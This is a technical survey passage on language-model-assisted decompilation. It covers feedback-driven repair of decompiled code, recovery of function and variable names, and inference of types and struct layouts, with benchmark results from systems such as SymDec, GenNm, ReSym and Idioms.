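One function in the paper sorts four integers. Ghidra decompiled it from an O3 binary into a tangle of `goto` statements and block memory copies. After two rounds of repair, the code compiled but failed four of its ten tests. In the third round, the model replaced the code with six compare-and-swap steps, which passed every test. These steps correctly sort any four integers, but the original source used an insertion loop, so the repair restored the function's behaviour without recovering how the programmer wrote it.

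Inlining accounted for 39% of the remaining failures on the full set, because it left no separate function to repair. Another 31% were logic errors. In a further 26%, the function's signature did not match the one the test program expected, which can make a function fail even if its body is correct.

### Running the repaired function inside the original program

A function is hard to test in isolation if it depends on global variables or on data that other functions have prepared. PCodeTrans avoids this by running each repaired function inside the original program. It compiles the function as a small library and loads it when the program starts. It then overwrites the beginning of the old function in memory with a jump to the new one. The new function can use the program's data and call its other functions, and PCodeTrans checks it with the program's official test suite.

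If a test fails, PCodeTrans first looks for memory errors with AddressSanitizer. If it finds none, it sets breakpoints at matching places in the original and new functions, runs both on the failing input, and compares their variables and the branches they take. In one case, Hex-Rays had given a variable an unsigned type, so a check for a negative value could never succeed. In the traces, the original program entered the branch after this check and the new version skipped it. The model fixed the error with a single type conversion.

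With GPT-5.1, 96.84% of the functions from stripped coreutils binaries and 98.38% of those from stripped binutils binaries compiled and passed the tests. The figures for Hex-Rays were 55.34% and 73.03%, even with the same declarations supplied. A function that the tests never run also counts as a pass, so these percentages depend partly on how many of the functions the tests run.

Most of the improvement also came from getting the code to compile. Of roughly 13,500 functions in the stripped coreutils binaries, only 451 compiled and then failed a test. Runtime feedback fixed 239 of these, mostly through the breakpoint traces. Some of the failures involved indirect calls where Hex-Rays had lost an argument. The traces pointed to the right call, but they recorded C variables instead of processor registers, so the model could not identify the missing argument.

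Small error rates add up over a whole program. Every function passed in 81.48% of the unstripped coreutils programs, but in only 25.92% of the stripped ones. Cui and colleagues replaced one function at a time, even in programs where every function passed. Each replacement still used the original program's data, so the recovered functions cannot yet be compiled into a separate program.

### Training a model to use feedback

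Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, trained a model specifically for this kind of revision. It gets up to three turns, and receives compiler errors, crashes or failed tests after each one. Each turn earns a score based mainly on whether the code compiles and passes the tests, with smaller contributions for resembling the source. The reward for the whole sequence is:

```
reward = last score
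       + 0.05 × first score
       + 0.15 × average score before the last turn
       − 0.20 × average drop below the best earlier score
```

The final term discourages edits that undo earlier progress. Suppose two attempts both start at 1.0 and end at 1.6, but the first scores 0.4 on the middle turn and the second scores 1.2. If we ignore a small tolerance for minor drops, the first earns about 1.70 in total and the second about 1.82.

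The table compares AutoDecompiler with DeepSeek-V4, a general-purpose model, working from IDA's pseudocode. The figures are average re-executability.

| System | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, one attempt | 71.95% | 60.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4 in DecLLM's loop | 83.54% | 67.40% |
| DeepSeek-V4 in a general coding agent | 93.75% | 60.87% |
| AutoDecompiler, 6.7 billion parameters | 94.13% | 64.77% |
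| AutoDecompiler, 30 billion parameters | 98.67% | 68.27% |

Given the same three turns, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 21 points higher on HumanEval after reinforcement learning than at an earlier stage of training, but only 2.5 points higher on MBPP. The developers chose the reward weights using HumanEval, so the MBPP result is probably a better guide to how much the training helps elsewhere. DecLLM's loop, which involves no training, did better on MBPP than the 6.7-billion-parameter model and almost as well as the 30-billion-parameter one.

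AutoDecompiler also depends heavily on the tools it trained with. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score fell from 94.13% to 65.25% when the binaries came from the Clang compiler instead of GCC, and to 50.58% when the pseudocode came from Ghidra instead of IDA. In the Ghidra test, a single attempt by DeepSeek-V4 scored slightly higher, at 53.96%.

### Searching for inputs that expose a difference

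*CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery* (Kohli, Raghava and colleagues, 2026) presents CHISEL, a repair loop that, unlike most of those above, does not need a test suite. Once the code compiles, a fuzzer generates inputs to suit the function's argument types and runs both the recovered code and the original binary on them. CHISEL sends any difference in behaviour back to the model. It also stores earlier differences and returns the best version it has produced, in case a late edit makes the code worse.

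A fuzzer may never find a difference between the original and recovered code if only a few input values trigger it. *Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a request fits inside a buffer. The recovered version adds the request's offset and length as 32-bit unsigned numbers and compares the sum with the buffer's size. An offset of 4,294,967,295 and a length of 1 add up to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the recovered code accepts a request far outside the buffer, which the original rejects. The two versions agree whenever the sum does not wrap around, so ordinary boundary tests would all pass.

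Their system, SymDec, finds such inputs with symbolic execution. *D-Helix*, by Zou, Khan and colleagues, had earlier used a similar comparison to find and correct errors in decompilers' own rules. SymDec instead gives the results to a language model, which edits the recovered code.

SymDec explores the original binary and the recompiled candidate separately, since the two may have quite different branches and loops. For each path through a function, it records the condition that an input must meet to follow the path and a formula for the resulting output. It then takes one path from each binary and asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, for an input *x* such that:

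```
P(x)  and  Q(x)  and  f(x) ≠ g(x)
```

*P* and *f* are the condition and output of the original's path, and *Q* and *g* are those of the candidate's path. In the faulty `total_cost` example, both versions return zero for an order with no items, so no *x* satisfies the constraints. For an order with one item of price *p* and count *c*, the original returns *p* × *c* and the candidate returns *p* + *c*. The solver can find values for which these differ, such as *p* = 4 and *c* = 3.

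The solver's model of the program may be wrong, so SymDec runs both binaries on the proposed input to confirm that the outputs differ. If they do, the language model receives the input, both outputs and a note of whether the difference is in the return value or in memory that the function wrote to. SymDec must repeat the comparison after every edit before it can accept the code.

Hu and colleagues tested SymDec on 120 functions, half from ExeBench and half from DecompileBench (a different dataset from Decompile-Bench). They compiled each function for two processors at four optimisation levels, giving 960 tasks with ten tests each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the edits. By the end, the code for 97.2% of the tasks passed all ten tests.

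Hu and colleagues checked the first version in each run that passed all ten tests, to find out what the tests had missed. Symbolic comparison found a confirmed difference from the original in 4.5% of these versions, and fuzzing for about the same length of time found one in 2.4%. The true share is probably higher than 4.5%, because many of the symbolic comparisons did not finish. The tests were also fairly weak, and on average they left about a quarter of each function's branches untested.

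In a separate experiment to measure how useful the feedback was for repair, Hu and colleagues gave the model one chance to fix each candidate that compiled but failed at least one test. With the failed tests as feedback, 90.1% of the revised versions passed all ten tests. Adding differences found by fuzzing raised this to 90.7%, and adding those found by symbolic comparison raised it to 93.3%. These gains are modest, given that results varied by about two points across the three trials.

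When SymDec reports no difference, it has compared every pair of paths it needed to, but only for buffers up to a fixed maximum size and with simplified models of external functions. It compares return values and memory that the function reaches through its arguments, and does not fully cover files, global variables or interactions between threads. In 56.5% of the 960 tasks, the final code passed the tests and SymDec completed the comparison without finding a difference. For most of the others, the comparison timed out or was only partly complete. Some differences that SymDec finds may involve inputs that the real program would never pass to the function.

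### Costs and shortcuts

A repair loop needs several model calls for each function. Agent4Decompile averaged 1.5 to 2.3 rounds per binary. PCodeTrans allows each function up to five repairs for compiler errors and three for runtime errors. The stripped binutils programs contain 1,813 functions on average, so one program could need up to about 14,500 repairs, although most functions need far fewer than the limit. SymDec allows only three edits per function, but each comparison also runs symbolic execution for up to a minute on each binary.

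The stronger checks also require running the original binary, which is easy for a Linux command-line tool but much harder for firmware that expects particular hardware. PCodeTrans needs a good test suite too, and vendors rarely ship one with a stripped binary. In the SymDec experiments, Hu and colleagues supplied the argument and return types of each function, which an analyst would normally have to recover first.

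A model can also pass a check without restoring the original behaviour. In the earlier example, `total_cost` could pass its only test with the line `return 11;`. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of overfitting semantic drift, and report it in 75% of the failures where the code ran but tests caught a wrong output. In both Agent4Decompile and SymDec, the tests that guide the repairs also determine the pass rate, so overfitting that passes all of them counts as a success. The repair agent in CODEFUSE-DEBENCH has a similar weakness because it may add minimal stand-ins for missing functions to make a program link, even if they don't behave like the real functions.

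A repair that improves the code can still be harmful in security work. Hu and colleagues use "repair" to mean reproducing the original binary's behaviour, including any bugs. A repair loop that treats every memory error as a decompilation mistake could remove a real vulnerability from the recovered code, and an analyst reading that code would then have no reason to suspect that the binary is vulnerable.

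## How are lost function and variable names recovered?

Decompiled code can pass every behavioural test and still be full of names like `FUN_00101149` and `iVar1`. Compiler errors and failed tests can't help a tool choose better names, so it has to guess them from how the code uses each value.

### Clues in the code

In the pseudocode for `total_cost`, `iVar1` starts at zero, grows on every pass through the loop and becomes the return value. Programmers usually call such a variable something like `total` or `sum`. `iVar2` counts up from zero, so it is probably `i`, and `param_2` limits the loop, so it could be `n`, `len` or `count`. But the function alone doesn't show that the values it multiplies are prices and counts. That clue has to come from elsewhere, such as the words "Total due" in a caller.

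Library calls help because stripping leaves their names in place, and constants can help too. *Beyond Classification* (Jiang, Jin and Lin, 2025) describes a function from botnet malware, which lets an attacker control infected devices. The function calls the random-number generator `rand` and tries again if the first number is 0, 10 or above 223, because internet addresses that start with those numbers are reserved. From the pseudocode, the paper's model named the function `get_random_ip`. The programmer had named it `getRandomPublicIP`.

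Rule-based decompilers already use some of these clues. *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that builds a network packet. IDA calls one variable `s` because the function passes it to `memset`, a library function that fills a block of memory. The programmer had called it `packet`. IDA calls another variable `n`, which correctly suggests a length but doesn't show what the length belongs to. The programmer had called it `ip_hdrlen`, the length of the packet's header.

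### Scoring a guess

The simplest measure is exact match, the share of predicted names that are identical to the originals. It is very strict, since two developers independently choose the same name for the same function only 6.9% of the time, according to a finding cited in *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026).

Most recent papers split names into words and give partial credit:

```
precision = matching words / words in the predicted name
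recall    = matching words / words in the original name
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the programmer had called the second parameter of `total_cost` `item_count` instead of `n`. Four possible guesses would score as follows:

| Guess | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `item_count` | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
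| `count` | No | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Yes |
| `item_price` | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| `len` | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Word matching ranks `item_price` above `len`, although `len` is a reasonable name for the number of items and `item_price` is wrong. Semantic measures are meant to fix this. One common method uses CodeWordNet, a collection of related words in code released with SymLM, an earlier naming system. If CodeWordNet lists `len` and `count` as synonyms, the F1 score for `len` rises to 0.67, but `item_price` still gets credit for the word `item`.

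A language model can also score recovered names. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each name from 1 to 5, once for how well it fits the program's context and once for how accurately it describes the variable. This can give credit for a pair like `wait_sec` and `timeout`, which share no words.

Papers do not always apply the formulas the same way. In an example from Won and colleagues, the original name is `extract_trim_name` and the guess is `get_file_name`. If `get` counts as a synonym of `extract`, two of the three words match on each side, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Won and colleagues give 0.8 because they leave the wrong word `file` out of the precision calculation. *Function Name Recovery in Stripped Binaries* (2026) re-evaluates four function-naming models on a common dataset and concludes that lenient scoring can greatly overstate how useful the models are to an analyst.

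### Choosing names from a list

One early approach treated renaming as statistical machine translation. It aligned decompiled code with the original source and learned which names tended to appear in which contexts. Debin (2018) worked on an intermediate language closer to assembly than to C. It represented facts about the code as a graph of probabilities and chose names that fitted together. Its evaluation covered 9,000 binaries and counted only exact matches.

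DIRE took pseudocode as input. It learned from decompiled functions paired with the names the programmers had chosen, using a dataset of 3.1 million functions from GitHub. DIRTY used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and alternated between predicting a variable's name and its type. According to Xu and colleagues, DIRTY was a 5.1 percentage point improvement over the system its developers compared it with.

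In *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, Pal, Bajaj and colleagues applied transfer learning to decompiler output. They trained their model, VarBERT, first on about five million functions written by people, which are plentiful, and then on scarcer pseudocode from IDA and Ghidra. An early version reproduced the original name exactly up to 84% of the time. But Won and colleagues point out that its pseudocode came from binaries with debug information, which leaves structs intact and makes the task easier. Xu and colleagues measured VarBERT's precision at 27% to 30% on fully stripped binaries, with stricter rules against overlap between training and test data.

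VarBERT can only predict names that appeared in its training data. For the header length in the packet example, it predicted `duk_len`, a name from an unrelated program, because `ip_hdrlen` was not on its list. It also favors common names over rare ones. It named the packet `buffer`, which was the first argument to `memset` more than 500 times in the training data, compared with 25 times for `packet`. More than half of all the names appeared just once.

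### GenNm: context and preferences

GenNm, built by Xu and colleagues, generates names from fragments instead of choosing them from a list, so it can produce `ip_hdrlen` even if only the parts of that name were in its training data. It is a fine-tuned code model, and its developers tried base models with 2, 7 and 34 billion parameters. It takes a function's pseudocode and a list of the placeholders to rename, and outputs a name for each.

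GenNm works in rounds. It first names the variables in every function separately. It then adds information from neighbouring functions to each input and tries again. From callers, it takes the line that makes the call, and from the functions being called, the list of parameters, both with the names it has predicted so far. Suppose the function that calls `total_cost` also reads order lines from a file, and GenNm has named its variables `order_items` and `num_items`. In the next round, the input for `total_cost` would include this line:

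```c
FUN_00101149(order_items, num_items)
```

The model now has evidence that `param_1` holds items in an order, which it could not get from the function's own code. GenNm's training examples include the same kind of context. When the rounds produce different names for a variable, GenNm picks the name most consistent with those of the variables that exchange data with it.

A second stage of training counters the bias towards common names. Xu and colleagues collected 20 answers from the model for each training example. They looked for cases where it had made a mistake but one of its other answers was much closer to the programmer's name. Each case gives a better and a worse name, and training reduces this loss:

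```
loss = − log σ( β × [ log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse)) ] )
```

*P* is the probability that the model gives a name, and *P₀* is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sensitive the loss is to changes in the model's probabilities. For example, the frozen copy might give `iVar1` the name `result` with probability 0.4 and the better name `total` with probability 0.2. At first the model gives the same probabilities as the copy, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to about 0.22 (with β set to 1). Comparing the model with the frozen copy also discourages it from changing more than necessary.

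On VarCorpus, a dataset of Linux packages, average precision was 41.2% for GenNm, 29.8% for VarBERT and 31.7% for ReSym, a system that also recovers types. Most of GenNm's gain came from using context from other functions during both training and inference. For the 16% of variables whose original names never appeared in training, precision was 22.8% for GenNm, 17.3% for ReSym and 8.5% for VarBERT. In a separate test on 1,000 functions, GPT-4 reached 31.4% with three examples in its prompt, and GenNm reached 42.7%.

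Xu and colleagues also tried GenNm on real malware, where it renamed two variables, `j` and `v73`, to `cmd_ptr` and `matched_cmd`. The new names make it much easier to see that a loop looks up and runs commands from a remote server.

### Function names

A function's name has to summarize the whole function, usually in two or three words. Jiang and colleagues built SymGen by fine-tuning the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama to write such names. Its input is Ghidra's pseudocode with the function's placeholder name hidden, because the address in a name like `FUN_00101149` is only a distraction.

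SymGen is trained in two stages. It first learns to describe pseudocode in about a sentence, using example descriptions that Code Llama wrote from the original source code. It then learns to predict the programmer's name for the function. The descriptions contain information that names leave out, and training on them first raised the F1 score by about 6% in relative terms. The choice of input had a much larger effect, with SymGen scoring about four times as high on pseudocode as on assembly.

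Jiang and colleagues compiled 33 open-source C projects for four processors at four optimisation levels, and trained a separate model for each combination. SymGen's average F1 score was 0.277, with large differences between processors:

| Processor | SymGen | SymLM |
|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | 0.380 | 0.100 |
| x86-32 | 0.330 | 0.111 |
| Arm | 0.262 | 0.088 |
| MIPS | 0.137 | 0.121 |

Some errors occur because the binary no longer contains the necessary information. SymGen named a function `assign` when its original name was `set_uint32`, which stores a 32-bit unsigned integer. Stripping had removed the type and left a plain assignment. Other errors come from project-specific prefixes. For `dico_handle_command`, SymGen wrote `do_command`, which has an F1 score of only 0.4, although an analyst would probably find it just as useful.

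Restored names can also help restore others. On firmware from internet-connected devices, SymGen's score rose by 259% when the pseudocode included the original variable names and types. Predicted names would presumably help less, since some would be wrong.

### REBench

Results from different papers are hard to compare because their datasets, code preparation and scoring rules differ. Won and colleagues built REBench as a common test. They compiled 96 projects for four processors at optimisation levels O0 to O3 and made two copies of each binary, one with debug information and one stripped.

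Establishing the correct answers without making the task easier is difficult. Without debug information, Ghidra splits a local struct into separate variables, as Hex-Rays did with `Point`. REBench gives the model this harder, stripped version. It uses the copy with debug information to record which variable occupies each byte of the stack, then looks up each stripped variable's position in that record. It also replaces the decompiler's own names with uniform placeholders such as `VAR1` and `FUNC1`. Won and colleagues removed duplicates and functions with fewer than ten lines.

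They fine-tuned seven open models with 13 to 15 billion parameters. The table shows F1 scores for variable names on x86-64, with credit for synonyms:

| Model (year) | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 0.207 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| WizardCoder (2023) | 0.201 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen (2025) | 0.196 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 0.191 | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
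| Qwen3 (2025) | 0.105 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| CodeLlama (2023) | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.015 |

Four of the models' scores fall from about 0.2 at O0 to about 0.05 at O1. Won and colleagues attribute this to optimisations that remove the clues models rely on. That cannot be the whole explanation, because there is no such drop on 32-bit x86 or MIPS, where scores are low at every level. REBench's method may also contribute, because it looks up the correct answers by stack position, and optimised x86-64 code keeps many variables in registers instead. The number of x86-64 variables in the dataset falls from 3.65 million at O0 to 1.65 million at O1, so the O0 and O1 scores are measured on quite different sets of variables.

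Optimisation did not make function names harder to recover. The best F1 score on x86-64 was about 0.16 at every optimisation level, and on 32-bit x86 it was about 0.38. Types were harder to recover than names. REBench counts a type as correct only if it matches exactly, and no model scored above 0.04 on x86-64 or 0.06 on any processor.

These scores probably understate what language models can do. The inputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the models often skipped placeholders or ignored the required format. The models also depended on the decompiler whose output they were trained on. On device firmware, WizardCoder scored 0.20 for variable names with Ghidra's pseudocode and 0.02 with IDA's. Won and colleagues left out large commercial models, and the newest models they tested date from 2025, so REBench provides little evidence about the much larger models available in late 2026. By its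 own ratings, GPT-5-mini, which is newer than any of the seven, roughly matched SK2Decompile's naming model.

### Names remembered from public code

A model can also get a name right because it has already seen the answer. Open-source projects copy a lot of code from one another, and 77.9% of the 2.2 million functions that Jiang and colleagues compiled were duplicates. Simple checks miss many duplicates because the same function contains different addresses in different binaries. SymLM's F1 score was 0.73 in its developers' tests but only 0.105 on Jiang and colleagues' deduplicated data. Jiang's team attributes the difference largely to leakage, meaning that test functions also appear in the training data.

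Placeholders can leak answers too. A decompiler may name a global variable after its address, for example `qword_409abc`. If one function in a program is in the training data and another is in the test, the model can learn that `qword_409abc` means `message` and repeat it. Xu and colleagues therefore kept all the functions of a program on the same side of the split. Their results on VarCorpus show how much precision depends on what the model has already seen:

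| Most closely related code in the training data | VarBERT | ReSym | GenNm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other projects only | 20.9% | 23.5% | 29.5% |
| Other programs from the same project | 32.5% | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| Other functions from the same program | 50.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |

(The last row comes from a sample of 15% of the programs.) *BLens* (2024) also reports that function-naming accuracy drops sharply on projects outside the training data.

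The middle row is realistic for some work, such as analysing new malware from a group whose earlier code is available. The first row is a better guide for a commercial program whose makers have never published any source code.

Leakage from a base model's original training, which usually includes a lot of public code, is harder to rule out. Jiang and colleagues removed the last five lines of each test function's pseudocode and asked Code Llama to complete it. Because it never reproduced the missing lines exactly, they concluded that the test functions had not leaked. But this only tests whether the model remembers the pseudocode. A model that remembers the original source could still recognise a well-known function from its structure or text and recall its name. That ability would be useful to an analyst, but not for code that was never public.

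### Plausible wrong names

The models in REBench sometimes answered with Ghidra-style placeholders such as `local_18`. These errors are easier to notice than plausible wrong names, because a placeholder shows that the original name wasn't recovered. GenNm may often produce plausible wrong names, since GPT-4 rated its names higher for fitting the program's context than for describing the particular variable.

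A slightly wrong name can hide a vulnerability. Suppose a model gives the name `size` to the second parameter of `total_cost`. A size is usually a number of bytes, but this parameter is the number of eight-byte items in an array. If a caller passes the array's size in bytes, the loop reads eight times too far, past the end of the array. The name `size` makes that call look correct, whereas an analyst who saw `param_2` would have had to work out what the parameter meant and might have noticed the bug.

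Wrong names can also spread between functions, because GenNm uses its predictions for one function as evidence about the functions around it. A mistake in a caller can influence the names in every function it calls, and those names would then seem to confirm the mistake. Such misleading names can affect human analysts as well as models.

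## How are lost types and data structures recovered?

A variable's type, unlike its name, affects what a program does. In C, a type determines how many bytes a value occupies, and a struct definition determines where each field lies in memory. If a tool puts the field `count` at the wrong offset, the recovered code reads the wrong bytes.

### From memory accesses to a struct

Type-recovery tools rely on the same clues as rule-based decompilers, mainly how the program uses each value. Zheng and colleagues call this "duck typing". Take the two instructions that read memory in the `total_cost` loop:

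```
mov   eax, [rdi+rcx*8]     ; read 4 bytes at position 8 × i
imul  eax, [rdi+rcx*8+4]   ; multiply by the next 4 bytes
```

1. The tool finds the variables by grouping accesses to registers, stack positions and other memory. Here `rdi` holds one variable and `rcx` another.
2. It collects the uses of each variable. The code adds a multiple of eight to `rdi` and reads memory at the result, while `rcx` goes up by one on every pass.
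3. It infers types. `rdi` must hold an address, and the stride of eight suggests an array of eight-byte elements. The program reads four bytes at offset 0 of each element and four at offset 4, then multiplies them as integers, which suggests a struct with two integer fields.
4. It merges evidence across functions. If a caller passes its variable `v5` as the first argument, `v5` should have the same type as `items`, so every other use of `v5` is further evidence.

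As before, the data could be a plain array of integers. The integers could also be unsigned, because the low 32 bits of a product don't depend on whether the numbers are signed. Other functions may contain clues. If one prints the value at offset 4 with `printf` and `%u`, for example, the field is probably unsigned. Without such clues, a decompiler has to pick a default. In an example from an early version of *Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025), a struct has six integer fields for the date and time, and Hex-Rays shows it as an array of integers.

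### Constraints and probabilities

Many tools turn these clues into constraints. Three constraints for `total_cost` might be:

```
read 4 bytes at items + 8i       →  items points to 8-byte elements
                                    with a 4-byte field at offset 0
read 4 bytes at items + 8i + 4   →  the elements also have
                                    a 4-byte field at offset 4
call total_cost(v5, v6)          →  type(v5) ≤ type(items)
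```

The last line means that `v5` must have every property that `total_cost` requires of `items`. A solver then looks for the most specific types that satisfy all the constraints. TIE, Retypd and BinSub work this way. Their conclusions are easy to explain, but Zheng and colleagues note that many variables have too few constraints. If a program only copies a value, the solver falls back on a generic type.

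Clues can also conflict. If another function sets all the order data to zero, four bytes at a time, that suggests a plain array of integers, while the stride of eight in `total_cost` suggests a struct. *OSPREY* (2021) handles such cases by treating clues from memory accesses and data flow as probabilities instead of strict rules. It recovers the offsets and sizes of fields, but not their names.

TYGR learns from examples how to weigh the clues. It represents a function as a graph, with values as nodes and operations such as loads and additions as the links between them. A graph neural network repeatedly passes information along the links. For instance, if the program uses a sum as an address, that is evidence that one of the numbers added is a pointer. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) report that TYGR beat earlier systems by at least 26.1% in overall accuracy and 10.2% on structs.

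*TRex* (Bosamiya, Woo and Parno, 2025) argues that tools should stop trying to recover the programmer's types, because the binary often doesn't determine them. The paper gives pairs of functions that GCC compiles to identical instructions. In one pair, the first function keeps two integers on the stack as separate variables and the second keeps them in a two-field struct. In another pair, one function adds an index to a pointer and the other adds two 64-bit integers.

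TRex, a tool by Bosamiya and colleagues, infers types that describe the binary's behaviour. It first records which operations the program applies to each value. For `price`, these are a four-byte read and a 32-bit multiplication. C has no type that allows only those operations, so TRex outputs a close match such as `int`. It produced better types than Ghidra on 123 of 125 binaries, according to a metric the team designed for this goal.

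TypeForge, also from 2025, uses constraints to generate candidate structs and a language model to choose among them. The final version of *Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) describes the selection as a double-elimination contest, in which a candidate drops out after losing twice.

### Why structs are harder than basic types

A basic type can usually be narrowed to a few candidates. A four-byte value that the program multiplies as an integer is almost certainly an `int` or an `unsigned int`. A struct has far more possible layouts because it can have any number of fields, each with its own offset, width and type, and a field can itself be a struct. Structs in RealType, a dataset Dramko and colleagues built from C projects on GitHub, average 17.6 fields, including those of nested structs. A tool with an independent 95% chance of getting each field right would get all the fields of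 an 18-field struct right about 40% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would do so about 15% of the time.

Most functions also use only some of a struct's fields, which Dramko and colleagues call the scattered evidence problem. Suppose each item in an order had a four-byte tax code after the count. The stride in `total_cost` would grow to twelve bytes, which would at least show that the struct had four more bytes. But a function that receives a pointer to a single item and reads only its price would not reveal the other fields.

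Benchmarks often avoid this difficulty. In RealType, 53.4% of functions use a struct or union (a union's fields share the same memory), compared with 1.9% in ExeBench's test set. Exact-match scores are low even for types in general, as the REBench results showed.

### ReSym: proposals from models, merged by rules

*ReSym* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to propose names and types for one function at a time, and program analysis to reconcile the proposals. Its two models are fine-tuned copies of StarCoder, a 3-billion-parameter code model. VarDecoder takes IDA's pseudocode and proposes a name and type for each variable. FieldDecoder interprets expressions that access memory at an offset. For `*(int *)(a1 + 28)`, it might predict that `a1` is a pointer to a `Buffer` and that the expression accesses the `Buffer`'s `type` field.

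Xie and colleagues made training data by using debug information to find which bytes each source variable occupied, then matching these with the variables in the stripped pseudocode. When IDA had split one struct into several variables, as Hex-Rays did with `Point`, they labelled the first with the struct's name and type and the rest with a dash. These labels let VarDecoder learn to regroup the pieces. It identified such groups, including split arrays, with an F1 score of 85.9%.

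The program analysis sorts variables from the whole program into groups that should share a type:

- If a value flows from one variable to another, both belong in the same group.
- If a caller passes a variable to a function, the variable belongs with the matching parameter.
- The previous rule does not apply to parameters that accept any type, such as the first parameter of `memset`. ReSym looks for these by checking whether the variables passed to a parameter have incompatible fields, such as eight bytes at offset 0 in one and four bytes at offset 4 in another.

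ReSym combines all the field proposals for a group into one struct. If several functions propose different names for the same bytes, it compares each name with the others:

```
similarity = 2 × shared words / total words in both names
```

In one case, the proposals were `bufferSize`, `buffer` and `mySize`, the last from two functions. A simple vote would choose `mySize`, but ReSym chooses `bufferSize` because its total similarity to the other proposals is higher. `bufferSize` shares a word with each of the other three, so its total is 1/2 + 1/2 + 2/3, or about 1.67. The total for `mySize` is 1/2 + 1 + 0, or 1.5.

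On projects kept out of the training data, ReSym found 28.9% of the real fields, and 72.9% of the fields it proposed had the right offset and size. Without the merging step, it found only 16.8% of the real fields, and 74.9% of its proposals were correct. Merging therefore helped ReSym find many more fields while staying nearly as accurate, but it still missed most of them. Xie and colleagues attribute the misses partly to limits on input length and partly to gaps in the data-flow analysis, which can leave variables of the same type in separate groups.

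OSPREY found more fields than ReSym in the coreutils programs, but also proposed more wrong ones. Its recall was 60.2%, compared with 34.6% for ReSym, and its precision was 38.1%, compared with 81.9%. In the code that its analysis could reach from a program's `main` function, OSPREY's recall rose to 78.8% and its precision to 68.7%. OSPREY took almost nine minutes per program, while ReSym took 3.4 seconds.

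ReSym does not change the logic of the pseudocode. Xie and colleagues also trained the same base model to rewrite whole functions, and 68 of the 100 outputs they checked by hand changed what the code did.

### Idioms: writing the code and its types together

Idioms rewrites the whole function and defines every struct the function uses. LLM4Decompile can produce an expression like `VAR_0->VAR_5` without defining the struct, so a reader can't tell which bytes the expression refers to and a compiler rejects it. A separate type-recovery tool would not solve this, because its field names would not match those in the code.

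The model writes the function and then the type definitions in a single output. For `total_cost`, it might write `items[i].price * items[i].count` and then define a struct with those two fields. Because evidence about a type can be scattered across functions, the input contains Hex-Rays pseudocode for the function, then for its callers and the functions it calls, then for their neighbours, until the input is full.

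Dramko and colleagues trained five base models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 154,301 functions from RealType. They counted a struct as correct if the types and order of all its fields matched the source, ignoring names. For the best 7-billion-parameter model, adding neighbouring functions to the input raised the share of correct structs from 9.2% to 15.1%. The smallest model improved only from 6.0% to 6.4%. The extra context made little difference to whether the model's output performed the right operations, since the function's own pseudocode already shows them.

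One test function searches a hash table, a structure that uses a number computed from each item, called a hash, to decide where to store it. With neighbouring functions in the input, Idioms recovered the layout correctly. Without them, it defined a different kind of hash table that also seemed to fit the code, and it swapped two fields that hold pointers to functions. If compiled and run on the original program's data, the recovered code would call the hash function where the original calls the comparison function.

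The next table compares Idioms with standalone type-recovery tools, counting only function parameters. The first two columns cover all types, and the last two cover structs.

| System | All types, RealType O0 | All types, RealType O3 | Structs, coreutils O0 | Structs, coreutils O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 48.7% | 46.7% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| TRex | 28.2% | 25.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Retypd | 10.8% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
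| BinSub | 10.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| TypeForge | – | – | 3.9% | 1.2% |

TypeForge predicts only structs and unions, and it failed to run on RealType. All of its correct answers came from types that the decompiler had already inferred, for example by recognising calls to standard library functions. The comparison puts TRex at a disadvantage because TRex does not try to reproduce the source's types. Retypd's original code is not available, so Dramko and colleagues used a reimplementation that analyses one function at a time. They also turned off inlining when compiling RealType, so the O3 results may not hold for ordinary O3 binaries.

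### LOHRE: testing a type by running the code

A language model can propose a struct that looks reasonable but conflicts with how the program uses memory. *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks its proposed structs by running the function in an emulator. It uses the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Flash without fine-tuning.

LOHRE first proposes types from Ghidra's pseudocode and gives each field a confidence score of at most 0.5. It then picks the least certain field and prepares two inputs that differ only in that field. The function runs on both, and LOHRE compares how far each run got:

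```
depth = number of different basic blocks executed + number of external calls
```

Wrong types often make a function fail early, so the run that gets further is evidence for the version of the field it used. The model also receives a summary of how the program used the field's value, for example as an address or in a comparison. It then updates the types and confidence scores. This repeats until every relevant score reaches 0.9 or the function has been tested 20 times.

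In a similar hash-table function, the field at offset 8 was eight bytes wide and could have been a pointer or a 64-bit integer. LOHRE ran the function once with a pointer to a small struct in that field and once with an integer. The run with the pointer found an entry and returned normally, but the run with the integer crashed when the program tried to use the number as an address, so LOHRE kept the pointer type.

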